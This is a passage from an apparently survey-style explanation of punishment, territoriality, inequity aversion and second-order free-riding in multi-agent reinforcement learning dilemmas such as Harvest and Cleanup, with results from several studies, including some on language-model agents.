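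People have arrived at similar arrangements. Perolat and colleagues point to fisheries where crews divide the water into territories, and to laboratory volunteers who did the same with a computer-simulated resource. The volunteers often divided the whole resource among themselves, whereas in the experiment with one armed agent, only one of the twelve agents benefited from a protected stock.

Perolat and colleagues then gave the beam back to all twelve agents and changed how easy it was to guard a territory. They divided the map into four regions and varied the walls. In one version each region had a single entrance, in another it had several, and in a third there were no walls. The number and arrangement of apples were the same in all three. A fourth map also had single entrances, but the apples in its top left region were packed more densely, so they regrew faster.

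Rewards were less equal on the maps with single entrances. The first agent to learn how to keep others out of a region could take most of the rewards for a long time. To test whether this advantage lasted, the researchers tracked the later returns of the agent that had earned the most in the first 1,000 episodes. The others eventually caught up when the four regions were equally productive, but never did when one region was richer. On the maps with several entrances or no walls, the early leader had no lasting advantage. The single-entrance walls let one agent turn a small head start in learning into control of a region, even though they did not change what the agents could do to each other.

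Rooms with a single entrance did not help much in a later set of experiments. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of fast-running dilemma games, included a map with two rooms, each with one entrance, that an agent could defend by firing at anyone who came in. In another version, each room had two entrances and took two agents to guard. When agents learned from their own rewards, the return was 71 with one entrance, 69 with two and 67 on an open map. When all agents received the group's reward, the returns were 338, 342 and 420, respectively. By the study's measure of how well agents preserve the stock, the self-interested groups also left fewer than two apples on the map.

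Several things may explain why no agent profited from the defensible rooms. An apple with one neighbour took an average of 1,000 steps to grow back, compared with 100 in Perolat and colleagues' game, so even a successful guard would have waited a long time for its reward. The main training runs also used one neural network for all agents, which makes it harder for a single agent to specialise in guarding. The study does not report how often the agents fired, so they may never have learned to defend the rooms, or they may have defended them and still eaten all the apples inside.

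The walls limited the damage one agent could do. Guo and colleagues mixed agents trained on the group's reward with others trained on their own reward. On the open map, a single self-interested agent severely reduced the others' returns. In the two-room version, it took more than one, because an agent that had emptied one room still had to find its way into the other.

### An equilibrium in which everyone tags

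When every agent can tag, each agent's return depends on how many others tag. Perolat and colleagues mixed policies that tag with policies that don't, in every proportion from twelve taggers to none, and plotted the average returns on a Schelling diagram.

With policies taken from late in training, after 3,000 episodes, an agent earned more by tagging than by not tagging, whatever the other eleven did. Tagging was therefore the dominant choice, and in the only equilibrium all twelve agents tag. But the average return was highest when only five agents tagged. (One of the paper's reviewers thought the peak was at six, which would not change the conclusion.) Perolat and colleagues call the equilibrium socially deficient, meaning that the group could earn more with another mix of the same policies.

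In the herders' pasture, the group does best if everyone cooperates, but here it does better with five taggers than with none or twelve. Presumably too many agents harvest the stock when nobody tags, and the agents lose too much time to firing and time-outs when everyone does. The best mix is not stable, because each of the seven peaceful agents could earn more by switching to tagging.

The diagrams also show how one agent's choice affects the others. With policies from early in training (after 500 episodes), replacing a tagger with a non-tagger lowered the returns of all the other agents. In the late diagram, if more than five agents were already non-taggers, the same replacement helped the remaining taggers and hurt the non-taggers. The taggers may have gained because one fewer opponent could tag them. The non-taggers' loss is more surprising, since they also faced one fewer tagger. A likely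 explanation is that taggers also remove other harvesters, which leaves more apples for everyone still in play.

The analysis lets agents choose between only two fixed policies. Agents in training can also change how often they tag, where they tag and how they harvest, so they may reach outcomes other than the twelve-tagger equilibrium. The equilibrium still explains why agents that each pursue their own return would tag more than is good for the group. In the main experiment, tagging let the group recover from the collapse, but a mixture of taggers and non-taggers would probably have done better still.

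### Whether tagging enforces restraint

The recovery in Harvest resembles that of a community that has begun to punish overuse. If the agents were punishing overuse, selectivity would be positive, meaning that time-outs would fall more on agents that strip patches than on those that leave apples to regrow. Perolat and colleagues did not measure selectivity, but there are three reasons to doubt that it was positive.

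The agents have little information for identifying over-harvesters. Each agent sees all the others in the same red, and its neural network receives only the current view, so it cannot remember which agent took the last apple of a patch 20 steps earlier. It can react to a rival's position, but an agent waiting for a thin patch to recover is just as easy to hit as one about to take the last apples.

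A tagger also gains from removing a rival that harvests sparingly, because it can collect apples the rival would have eaten had it stayed. The target can learn from a hit that it is dangerous to stand near apples when another agent is close, but it has no reason to conclude that it should have taken fewer.

The amount of tagging over time also suggests that tagging does not work by deterrence. When punishment deters an offence, agents should punish less as the offence becomes rarer, as they did in Köster and colleagues' berry game. In Harvest, tagging continued to spread while the stock recovered, as one would expect if the time-outs themselves preserved the apples.

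The territories are a partial exception. An agent that guards a region fires only at those who enter, so it does enforce a rule, but the rule is exclusive access. The armed agent conserved its apples because it could expect to eat them later, and the agents it kept out went on to exhaust the rest of the map. Wu similarly interprets the recovery in the main experiment as the exclusion of competitors rather than voluntary restraint.

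A direct test would be to take a group that has recovered, stop its learning and disable the beam. The agents would continue to leave apples in thin patches if they had learned restraint, but would strip the map if time-outs had only kept their numbers down. Perolat and colleagues' control does not test this, because its agents never had a beam and so could not learn from being hit.

Wu comes closer to measuring whom agents hit. Each agent in that study has a reputation, which fixed rules calculate from what the others see it do. For example, an agent's reputation falls if it eats one of the last two apples in an observer's view, and rises if it stands next to such an apple without eating it. Agents trained without reputations directed a smaller share of their hits at agents with bad reputations than agents did in any of the three versions that used reputations. This share is an imperfect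 measure of selectivity because it also depends on how many agents have a bad reputation at the time. Still, the result fits the view that self-interested learners do not single out over-harvesters on their own.

Agents that can identify an over-harvester may still fail to stop it. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, tested eight large language models in a five-agent version of Harvest. A hit sends the target back to a starting point for 12 steps but doesn't change any agent's score. Unlike independent learners, these agents receive a written explanation of how apples regrow, can tell the others apart by letter, and keep notes from one 400-step trial to the next. Each group played five trials on the same map.

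Every team exhausted its orchard before the end of each trial. Teams made up only of Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, made their apples last much longer than other teams did, because the agents worked out that they should wait for regrowth. But from the third trial on, nearly all of them concluded that holding back was not worthwhile, since others would take the apples anyway.

Guo and colleagues also put one Claude agent in a group with four other models. In one game, Claude identified the agent that was stripping patch after patch and fired at it. It noted after the second trial that zapping this agent "once or twice did not stop it". The mixed groups emptied their orchards far sooner than the all-Claude teams, and Claude's return fell to the level of the other models. In other games, Claude concluded in its notes that leaving apples to regrow was futile and that it should eat fast.

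## Why fines curb over-harvesting but do not produce contributions

An agent that times out a rival can eat the apples the rival would have taken. A fine takes 1 point from the punisher and 50 from the target but leaves the target in the game, so an independent learner has little reason to fine anyone. Hughes and colleagues gave agents a reason by reducing the reward an agent learns from whenever others are doing better than it is. In Harvest, these agents used fines to stop over-harvesting. In Cleanup, where someone has to clean the river for apples to grow, the same change in reward brought no benefit, even though agents could still fine each other.

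### Envy and guilt as parts of the reward

The motive comes from a model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. People in laboratory games often give money away, or pay to hurt someone who has more, and the model explains this by assuming that they dislike unequal outcomes. If N players receive payoffs r₁ to r_N, player i's utility is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

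where the sums run over the other players. The α term is disadvantageous inequity aversion, a loss from having less than others. The β term is advantageous inequity aversion, a loss from having more. Hughes and colleagues call them simplified models of envy and guilt. Fehr and Schmidt argued that α is larger than β for most people, though later evidence is mixed.

The model assumes that everyone is paid at the same moment. In Harvest, one agent may eat an apple at step 40 and another at step 43, so a step-by-step comparison would put each of them ahead in turn. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare smoothed rewards, running totals in which old rewards fade:

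eⱼ(t) = γλ eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t).

Agent i then learns from the reward

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − α/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0).

The parameter λ controls how fast old rewards fade. Demir and colleagues, who use the same formula, set λ to 0.9 and γ to 0.99. An apple then counts for half its value after six steps and a tenth after 20, so the smoothed reward measures how well an agent has done lately. Every agent sees everyone's smoothed reward at every step. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) points out that agents may not have this information in realistic settings.

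A small example shows why an envious agent fines others. Hughes and colleagues got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose one of five agents has a smoothed reward of 8 and the other four have 2, and one of those four is envious, with the same α. Envy takes 5/4 × 6 = 7.5 points from its reward on this step. If it fines the leader instead, its own smoothed reward falls to 1 and the leader's to −42. It now trails only the three bystanders, by 1 point each, so it loses 3.75 points to envy and 1 point for issuing the fine, or 4.75 in total. This is 2.75 points less than it would have lost without fining, and the leader will stay behind for some time. The envious agent therefore has an immediate incentive to punish, even though the learning rule still gives it no credit for reforming its target.

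Hughes and colleagues tested the motive separately in three small games, in which two players sit in separate rooms and can affect each other only by pressing a button. In one game, the left player starts with twice as many apples, and the right player can press a button that destroys any apples the left player has not yet eaten. Envious agents pressed it even though it earned them nothing. In the other two games, guilty agents pressed buttons that sent apples to the other player, even when the apples came from their own supply.

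### Harvest: more apples and a large bill for fines

In the main experiments, groups of five agents played Harvest and Cleanup. The agents used an actor-critic method, in which a neural network estimates the expected reward and the agent repeats an action more often if it led to more reward than estimated. The baseline agents learned the same way but without the envy and guilt terms.

In Harvest, one envious agent among the five was enough to make the group's harvest sustainable. Envy raised apple consumption, sustainability and collective return well above the baseline, whereas guilt in all five agents improved them only slightly. Hughes and colleagues think guilt is a noisy signal in this game because who is ahead depends on the exact arrangement of the apples, which changes quickly.

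The fines, at 51 points each, used up much of what the group gained. Hughes and colleagues conclude from the gap between apple consumption and collective return that the agents cooperated in a "grossly inefficient manner". Jaques and colleagues report that these agents' best collective reward in Harvest was 750. Suppose the five agents issued only ten fines in 1,000 steps and finished at 750. They would have eaten 1,260 apples and lost the value of 510 of them to fines.

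Later studies suggest that the net gain is fragile. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) trained seven inequity-averse agents on a version of Harvest with the same fine. Their average collective return over eight runs was −1,935, compared with 211 for plain learners. The agents either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. Since apples can only add to the total, the negative return implies an average of at least 38 fines per episode. The runs varied so much (the 95% interval is ±4,576) that the average is a poor guide to a typical run. With nine agents, the average return fell to −12,818.

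Mohamed and colleagues suggest that an agent in a larger group can fall behind more agents, but they did not test this. Another possible cause follows from the formula. In the example above, the fine drops the leader to −42. If the leader were envious too, with α = 5, it would lose another 219 points of reward on that step alone, and the quickest way to narrow the gap would be to fine the others. A lone envious agent among plain learners does not provoke this response.

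Envy can also fail to curb over-harvesting, because two agents that strip the map at the same pace give each other hardly any reason to punish, however much damage they do. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained pairs of agents on Harvest with the same beam. The inequity-averse pair collected 0.43 points per step and the selfish pair 0.49, and both had nearly emptied the map by the end. Each figure comes from one training run, so the difference between them means little. But the selfish pair's rewards were almost equal, at 0.99 on a scale where 1 is full equality.

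Inequity aversion has also worked in a larger group. Demir and colleagues gave it to ten identical agents in a version of Harvest where time-outs deducted no points, and over ten runs these agents did better than learners without it.

### Cleanup: no gain from envy

In Cleanup, guilt improved cooperation but envy did not. In groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group earned a large collective return without losing much to fines.

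In Hughes and colleagues' explanation, an agent with guilt loses reward for being ahead when it eats and others do not. It learns by trial and error that cleaning the river is the fastest way to reduce this loss, because a cleaner river produces apples for the others to eat. Guilt therefore rewards cleaning itself, soon after the agent does it. However, a large part of the group must have guilt for this to work. A learner without guilt has no such incentive to clean and can live off the guilty agents' work.

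An agent can also stop being ahead by harvesting less. When Mohamed and colleagues gave agents a strong aversion to being ahead, their groups harvested nothing in any trial run. With a weaker aversion, groups of five reached a collective return of 964, compared with 248 for plain learners. For groups of three and seven, the researchers tried many combinations of weights. The best-scoring combination for each size had an envy weight of 0 and a guilt weight of 0.03, so adding envy apparently did not improve the score.

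Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in a two-agent Cleanup where the cleaning beam failed half the time. Inequity aversion raised equality from 0.34 to 0.60, but the pair cleaned no more than selfish agents (0.17 cleaning actions per step, compared with 0.18). In seven of ten runs, only one agent cleaned regularly. Rewards became more equal mainly because the free-rider left more apples for the cleaner. These agents could also fine each other. At first, when they acted at random, they did so often and their returns were negative, but they quickly learned not to fine at all.

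### Deterring an act and inducing one

In Cleanup, the agents with the highest recent rewards are those eating in the field while others clean, so envy should direct fines at free-riders. The difficulty lies in what a free-rider can do to avoid the next fine, rather than in whom envious agents fine.

In Harvest, suppose that an agent over-harvests a thin patch and scores more than an envious agent. The envious agent fires at it, and the target loses 50 points. After several such losses, the target learns to avoid whatever preceded them. It might move to another patch, keep its distance from the punisher, or wait. Nearly all such responses reduce harvesting of the thin patch, which gives the remaining apples time to seed new ones. The target therefore often cooperates just by avoiding the punisher, without having to learn how apples regrow or that restraint was the aim.

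Suppose an agent in Cleanup eats apples while the river fills with waste, and an envious agent fines it. The target can again move away, wait, or stay out of the beam's reach, but none of these responses removes any waste. To contribute, it has to walk to the river, face the waste and fire its cleaning beam, and do this repeatedly. A fine received in the apple field doesn't indicate that it should do any of this. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that punishment may push agents to explore new behaviour, but write that it "does not directly increase the attractiveness of waste cleaning".

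An agent can avoid fines for over-harvesting by standing idle as well as by cleaning. Fines would induce cleaning only if they fell on every alternative, including idleness. An envious agent has no motive to fine an idle one, which earns nothing and so is not ahead of anyone.

The reward formula implies two further obstacles:

- When the river is too dirty for apples to grow, every agent earns nothing. Nobody is ahead, so envy gives no reason to fine anyone, although this is when the group most needs a cleaner.
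- An envious agent that cleans makes its own position worse. Others eat the apples that result, and with α = 5 in a group of five, each apple eaten by an agent that is level or ahead costs the cleaner 1.25 points at once, and more on later steps while the apple still counts.

Distance adds to the problem, because a cleaner that wants to fine an eater has to stop cleaning and walk to the field.

This difference also explains why results from laboratory public goods games do not carry over to Cleanup. In the laboratory games, every token a player does not keep goes to the group, so a fine for keeping tokens also pushes players to contribute. Tang and colleagues' agents, which learned to contribute under punishment, played a game of this kind. In Cleanup, an agent can also stop harvesting without starting to clean the river.

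### Why the signal has to come early

Both games are hard for independent learners partly because the consequences of their actions arrive late. An agent that eats the last apple in a patch loses out on apples hundreds of steps later. Hughes and colleagues describe inequity aversion as an early warning system because the penalty for earning more or less than others arrives within a few steps of the behaviour that caused the gap.

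One test kept the penalties the same but delayed them, using the guilt signal in Cleanup and the envy signal in Harvest. The delay removed the benefit in both games, even though the agents still lost reward for inequality. The penalty therefore helps only if it comes soon enough after the act for the agents to connect the two.

In Harvest, the punisher must learn that it can reduce its own loss by firing at an agent that has pulled ahead, and the target must learn that eating too fast leads to fines. If the envy signal comes late, the agent that was ahead may already have moved out of range or fallen behind, so the punisher has less chance of learning when to fire. If it does fire, the fine comes long after the over-harvesting. Because the experiment delayed the envy signal, it cannot show whether the punisher or the target failed to learn. An experiment with a scripted punisher that fines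 each offence after a fixed number of steps would test the target's learning separately.

A large fine does not make up for a long delay. At a discount factor of 0.99, a 50-point fine that arrives 100 steps after an agent eats an apple still counts for about 18 points at the time of eating, far more than the apple's 1 point. An agent that could trace the fine to the apple would leave the apple alone. But by the time the fine arrives, the agent has taken 100 other actions, and a trial-and-error learner needs a great many repetitions to discover which action led to the fine.

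### The payoff argument

Hughes and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for why guilt suits one game and envy the other. It covers only the short term, when a defector earns d and a cooperator earns c, with d > c. If s is the share of agents that cooperate, the average payoff in a large group is d − (d − c)s.

Guilt lowers a defector's payoff in proportion to its lead over the average. With a guilt weight of g, the payoff becomes

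d − g(d − c)s,

and cooperators, who are never ahead, still get c. Cooperating pays better once gs > 1. The more agents cooperate, the further ahead a defector is, and the more it loses.

Envy lowers payoffs in proportion to how far cooperators fall below the average, which is (d − c)(1 − s). Cooperators lose k_C times this amount, partly through envy itself, and defectors lose k_D times this amount, mainly through the fines that envious agents impose. Cooperating pays better if

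(k_D − k_C)(1 − s) > 1.

The table shows how much an agent gains by defecting when d − c = 1, g = 3 and k_D − k_C = 2. The weights are invented.

| Share of agents cooperating | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither envy nor guilt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Guilt | 1 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1.4 | −2 |
| Envy with fines | −1 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |

Guilt cannot start cooperation, but it sustains cooperation once more than a third of the group cooperates. Envy's effect is strongest when nobody cooperates and weakens as cooperation spreads. With these weights, the group settles where half the agents cooperate and half keep defecting. There is always somebody to fine, which may partly explain why Hughes and colleagues' agents lost so much reward to fines in Harvest.

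The outcome therefore depends on what agents learn first. In Harvest they first learn to eat quickly, which is defection, and envy can lead other agents to fine them for it. In Cleanup, Hughes and colleagues argue, agents first learn behaviour that includes some cooperation. This is plausible because nobody can eat until somebody has cleaned. Guilt can then keep the cleaners cleaning, while fining has no chance to develop.

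The argument is more reliable about the direction of each effect than about its size. Guilt can make cooperation more rewarding than defection only if g is greater than 1, yet the guilt weight that worked best in training was 0.05. Smoothing closes part of the gap, because an agent loses reward for the same apple on several steps. With λ at 0.9, this multiplies the weight by about nine, which still leaves it below 0.5. The argument also treats cooperation and defection as the only choices, so an agent that stops defecting must cooperate. That is roughly true of Harvest, but in Cleanup an agent can also stay idle.

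The argument about fines depends entirely on the assumption of positive selectivity, that k_D is larger than k_C, which means that fines fall mainly on defectors. Hughes and colleagues give reasons to expect this, but their published measures (returns, apples eaten and sustainability) do not show whom the agents fined.

An envious agent chooses whom to fine by their recent income, which is only a rough sign of defection. In Harvest, an agent that eats from a dense patch collects apples quickly but does little harm, because the apples soon grow back. An agent that picks the last two apples of a thin patch earns only 2 points but destroys the patch. The envious agent has more reason to fine the agent at the dense patch.

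### When agents have unequal opportunities

Income is an even worse guide if agents differ in what they can earn. Demir and colleagues call a social dilemma asymmetric if the agents receive different payoffs for the same combination of choices. They illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one prisoner has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If this prisoner betrays a partner who stays silent, the betrayer serves five years and the partner serves three. An inequity-averse observer comparing the two sentences would conclude that the betrayer was the one treated unfairly.

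In a ten-agent Harvest experiment on how comparing rewards affects learning, five agents got 0.5 points per apple and five got 1.5. The beam imposed a 25-step time-out but no fine. With inequity aversion (α = 3, β = 0.05), the low-reward agents fell so far behind that they stopped moving, and the high-reward agents ate the remaining apples. Standing still does not narrow the gap, so the low-reward agents probably stopped because the envy penalty far exceeded what they could earn. If every agent ate one apple every five steps, a low-reward agent would earn 0.1 points per step and lose about 3 to the envy penalty.

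Social value orientation, a related method, had a more aggressive result. It penalises an agent when the ratio between its own smoothed reward and the others' average departs from a target, which in this experiment was equality. High-reward and low-reward agents fired equally often, but high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues infer that low-reward agents singled them out, since removing a high-reward agent narrows the gap. They count firing at an agent that has not defected as defection, so comparing raw rewards gave low-reward agents a reason to defect.

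None of these agents could impose fines, but the same logic suggests that envious punishers with a fining beam would hit cooperators. Suppose a high-reward agent carefully eats one apple every five steps, while a low-reward agent strips a patch at one apple every two steps. The careful agent earns 0.3 points per step and the greedy agent earns 0.25. An envious agent that earned less than both would have more reason to fine the careful agent. Selectivity would then be negative, and the fines would make over-harvesting more attractive to the agents they hit.

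Demir and colleagues' remedy is to compare each agent with its own record. They replace the smoothed reward with

êᵢ = (eᵢ − eᵢ,min) / (eᵢ,max − eᵢ,min),

where the minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest values that agent i has had so far. In the prisoners' example, scaling the payoffs in the same way gives the betrayer 1 and the silent partner 0, whichever of them has the previous conviction. In Harvest with unequal apple rewards, agents trained with this and two other changes were more cooperative. High-reward agents no longer spent more time out of the game than low-reward ones, and both types kept harvesting.

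One of the other two changes lets agents estimate how well the rest are doing from those they can see, so they no longer need everyone's rewards at every step. The second gives each agent its own weight on the social terms, which is heavier for agents that have an advantage. In Harvest, this weight is 6 for high-reward agents and 4 for low-reward ones. The researchers chose the values by hand for each game, so a designer using the method has to know beforehand which agents have the advantage.

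## Who pays for punishing, and when agents stop doing it

An envious agent fines others because each fine reduces its loss from envy. Without such a motive, a punisher loses c and gets no immediate return, while the whole group shares the benefit if a defector reforms. Agents that contribute but leave the punishing to others are second-order free-riders.

In the five-player public goods game from earlier, c and δ are both 0.7 and a contribution of 1 returns 0.6 to every player. Suppose four players contribute, one does not, and three punishments are enough to change its behaviour. If one contributor imposes all three, it loses 2.1 and then gains 0.6 per round, so it comes out ahead in the fourth round. After ten rounds its net gain is 3.9, while each of the other three contributors has gained 6. All four are better off than if nobody had punished, but each gains more when another contributor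 does the punishing.

A player who foresaw all this might still punish if it was sure that nobody else would. An independent learner is less likely to, because of how it estimates the value of its actions. Each time it punishes, it immediately loses 0.7. A single punishment changes the target's behaviour only slightly, so later rewards are nearly the same as if the agent had done nothing. Its estimate for punishing settles about 0.7 below its estimate for not punishing. If the target does reform after many punishments, both estimates rise together and the gap remains. The agent learns to stop punishing, often before any defector has learned to cooperate.

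One remedy is to punish agents that fail to punish. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025), in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, point out that punishing non-punishers is also costly, so the same problem can recur forever. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) assigned language-model agents fixed strategies, some of which punished non-punishers as well as defectors. When the model chose the size of the penalties, defectors took over by the second iteration. When the researchers set high penalties, agents switched to cooperative strategies. Because the researchers had told the agents whom to punish, the experiment provides little evidence about whether agents would choose to take on the cost of punishing.

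### Punishing as part of cooperating

In *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave their agents no choice about punishing. They placed 10,000 agents on a square grid, where each plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.1 and the cooperator loses 0.1. The agents use Q-learning and observe only how many of the five agents in their neighbourhood, themselves included, are cooperating. In each round, every cooperator has a 20% chance of punishing all its defecting neighbours, and cooperators are never punished. The punisher loses c for each neighbour it punishes, and each punished neighbour loses δ.

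An agent in this game can still avoid the cost of punishing, c, but only by defecting, so c is one of the costs of cooperating. The incentive condition left out c because it described a game in which an agent spent the same on punishing whether it cooperated or defected.

Without punishment, about 47% of the agents cooperated. When c was low, this share rose smoothly as punishment became stronger (higher δ). When c was 0.4, weak punishment was worse than none, because cooperation fell almost to zero. Cooperation still fell to zero when δ was 0.62, but when δ was 0.63 it declined at first, then recovered and settled at a high level.

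The jump occurs because the effect of punishment depends on an agent's neighbours. A cooperator loses the most from punishing when all its neighbours defect, and a defector loses the most from being punished when all its neighbours cooperate. The table gives the expected losses per round for c = 0.525 and δ = 1, a setting that Zhao and colleagues examined closely.

| Cooperating neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
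|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of punishing, if the agent cooperates | 0.420 | 0.315 | 0.210 | 0.105 | 0 |
| Loss from punishment, if the agent defects | 0 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.800 |
| Advantage that punishment gives to cooperating | −0.420 | −0.115 | 0.190 | 0.495 | 0.800 |

For an agent with k cooperating neighbours, punishment makes cooperating more attractive if

δk > c(4 − k).

The 20% chance of punishing cancels out because it applies to both sides. With these values, punishment encourages cooperation among agents with at least two cooperating neighbours and discourages it among the rest. Cooperation and defection can therefore each be self-sustaining.

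The agents' learned estimates followed a similar pattern. The agents first came to prefer defecting whatever their neighbours did, but later preferred to cooperate if at least two of the five agents in their neighbourhood were cooperating. Small clusters of cooperators could then grow and merge, which Zhao and colleagues compare to droplets forming in a gas. But in two runs with the same settings, cooperators took over the grid in one and died out in the other.

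The outcome also depended on the group's history, an effect called hysteresis. Zhao and colleagues set δ to 1, raised c gradually from 0 to 1, and then lowered it again. Over a middle range of costs, agents kept cooperating while the cost was rising but kept defecting while it was falling. To restore cooperation after a high cost has destroyed it, a designer therefore has to lower the cost below this whole range. With a δ of only 0.2, cooperation declined gradually as c rose, without a sudden jump.

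The fixed grid probably makes the second-order problem easier. A defector's four neighbours are the only agents that might have to punish it, and the only ones that benefit if it reforms. The agents still settled very slowly, and Zhao and colleagues ran each simulation for at least 10 million steps before measuring the share of agents that cooperated. This measure does not count the reward that punishment destroys.

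### Paying agents to punish defectors

Dasgupta and Musolesi let agents decide for themselves whether to punish after each round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Five agents play in episodes of ten rounds. Each agent uses a form of Q-learning to train separate neural networks for playing, punishing and, in some versions, choosing a partner. In direct punishment, each player decides whether to punish the other. In third-party punishment, two agents that took no part in the game each decide whether to punish one of the players.

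Every agent has a public reputation score. The score rises by 1 when the agent cooperates and by 2 when it punishes a defector. It falls by 1 when the agent defects and by 3 when it punishes a cooperator. In versions with partner selection, each agent uses the scores to pick a partner at the start of an episode. The partner cannot refuse, so popular agents play more games. In the other versions, partners are random.

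Reputation could in principle solve the second-order problem. An agent that punishes a defector loses reward, but others may see it as a good partner and choose it more often. To test whether this is enough, Dasgupta and Musolesi compared bonuses of 7 and 12 points for punishing a defector. Each punishment took 10 points from the punisher and 3 from the target.

| Action | Punisher | Target | Group |
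|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing a cooperator | −10 | −3 | −13 |
| Punishing a defector, with a bonus of 7 | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| Punishing a defector, with a bonus of 12 | +2 | −3 | −1 |

With the smaller bonus, agents stopped punishing and nearly all of them defected, whether punishment was direct, third-party or both. Partner selection did not prevent this. With the larger bonus, agents learned to punish defectors, and cooperation spread in every version. Each version ran 20 times, with 2,000 episodes per run.

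The timing of the benefit may explain why reputation did not make up for a loss of 3 points. The punisher loses the points immediately, but a better reputation can bring it more partners only from the next episode. Cooperating can also improve its reputation, and others see only the total score, so they cannot tell a punisher from an agent that has cooperated more often. Even with the larger bonus, agents learned to pick cooperators nearly every time but did not generally prefer punishers to non-punishers. With direct punishment, they came to favour agents that mostly punished defectors.

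The simulation creates the bonus, so the points don't come from any agent. The larger bonus therefore removes the second-order problem by having the designers decide who deserves punishment and supply the reward for punishing them. Dasgupta and Musolesi compare this to legal systems that let enforcers take an offender's property. In their simulation, however, the target loses only 3 points, too few to supply a bonus of 12.

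### More cooperation or more reward

With the larger bonus, populations with both direct and third-party punishment cooperated the most but earned the least total reward. They also reached their level of cooperation soonest. Populations with only third-party punishment cooperated the next most, and those with only direct punishment cooperated the least, with about 10% of agents still defecting at the end. Populations with direct punishment and partner selection earned the most by the end, closely followed by those with direct punishment but no partner selection. These totals include the losses from punishment and the bonuses.

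The difference comes from how often agents kept punishing cooperators. At first, direct punishers punished more than any other population and often punished cooperators. Defection was common for the first 350 episodes, which gave them many chances to learn whom to punish. They began to improve after about 140 episodes, and by about episode 265 they punished only defectors. Cooperation rose sharply from about episode 350, and by episode 475 these agents punished less than any other population.

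Third-party punishers were more selective from the start, so cooperation spread sooner. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that this left too few defectors for all the agents to learn whom to punish. Some agents kept punishing cooperators, and the group lost 13 points each time. Populations with both kinds of punishment had the same problem and twice as many chances to punish. Five agents with a partner each play 50 games per episode, which gives 100 decisions about punishing, or 200 if both kinds are available. If agents punished a cooperator in a tenth of those decisions, the group would lose 130 points per episode with one kind of punishment and 260 with both.

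Which kind of punishment looks better also depends on when one measures reward. Populations with third-party punishment had the highest total reward until about episode 412, because they cooperated earlier.

A bonus for each punishment becomes less effective as defectors become rare. Agents have fewer chances to earn it, so they punish less, and the remaining defectors have less reason to change. Dasgupta and Musolesi think this is why direct punishment left some defectors. In runs without partner selection, they also saw small cycles after episode 750, in which cooperation increased, free-riding followed, and punishment rose again. Partner selection smoothed out the cycles and slightly raised cooperation under direct punishment, but it slowed learning under third-party punishment.

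Defection spread when agents could see reputations while deciding whether to punish. Dasgupta and Musolesi conclude that punishment works better as a response to what the target has just done than to its whole record. In a version with reputation but no punishment or partner selection, every agent ended up defecting. Groups of up to 30 agents behaved much like groups of five.

### What spatial games add

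Both studies use matrix games, in which agents choose from a short list of moves and a table sets their payoffs. Punishing takes one decision, always reaches its target, and lowers the punisher's payoff by an amount the researchers set. The punisher also knows exactly what the target did.

In a grid world such as Harvest, a punisher also misses food while it chases its target. If it normally picks an apple every five steps, it misses two apples during a ten-step chase, worth twice the 1 point it loses by using the fining beam. Agents that keep eating avoid this loss and may also collect the apples the punisher leaves. Leaving punishment to others, or second-order free-riding, is therefore more tempting when food is plentiful, because a punisher then misses more apples during a chase.

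Punishers can also benefit privately when the environment is spatial. In the matrix games, a reformed defector benefits whoever plays with it next, whereas an agent that guards a territory in Harvest, as Perolat and colleagues' armed agent did, can eat most of the apples it saves. Time-outs also benefit the punisher directly, so the agents in Harvest kept tagging each other, while Dasgupta and Musolesi's punishers, for whom punishing was unprofitable, stopped altogether.

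In Köster and colleagues' berry game, agents move around and receive a bonus for punishing. The game inspired the larger bonus in Dasgupta and Musolesi's study, but they argue that it is not a social dilemma, because berries are abundant and an agent can do well without harming the group. The berry game therefore cannot show whether rewarding punishment would resolve a conflict over a scarce resource. Dasgupta and Musolesi's game contains such a conflict, but its agents don't have to find or catch others to punish them.

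### Language models offered costly punishment

Agents based on language models usually play after their training has ended. They can respond to earlier rounds in their prompt, but their weights do not change, so they cannot gradually unlearn punishing as Q-learners do. Whether they punish depends on their training, their instructions and the game so far.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models without training them further during the games. Groups of four played ten rounds of the standard public goods game, and each agent received 20 points per round. In the version with punishment, agents could spend up to 10 points on each target, who lost 3 points for every point spent.

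The option to punish usually increases contributions among people, but it reduced final-round contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by as much as 53% of the endowment. Contributions tended to fall further in models that spent more on punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.84 across eleven models. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change.

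Most models paid to punish. At the median, agents did so in 97% of runs and spent 2.5 points each per round. Four agents spending at that rate would destroy 40 points per round, counting both what they spend and what their targets lose. Full cooperation gives the group only 48 points more than it would have if nobody contributed, so this much punishment would cancel most of the possible gain.

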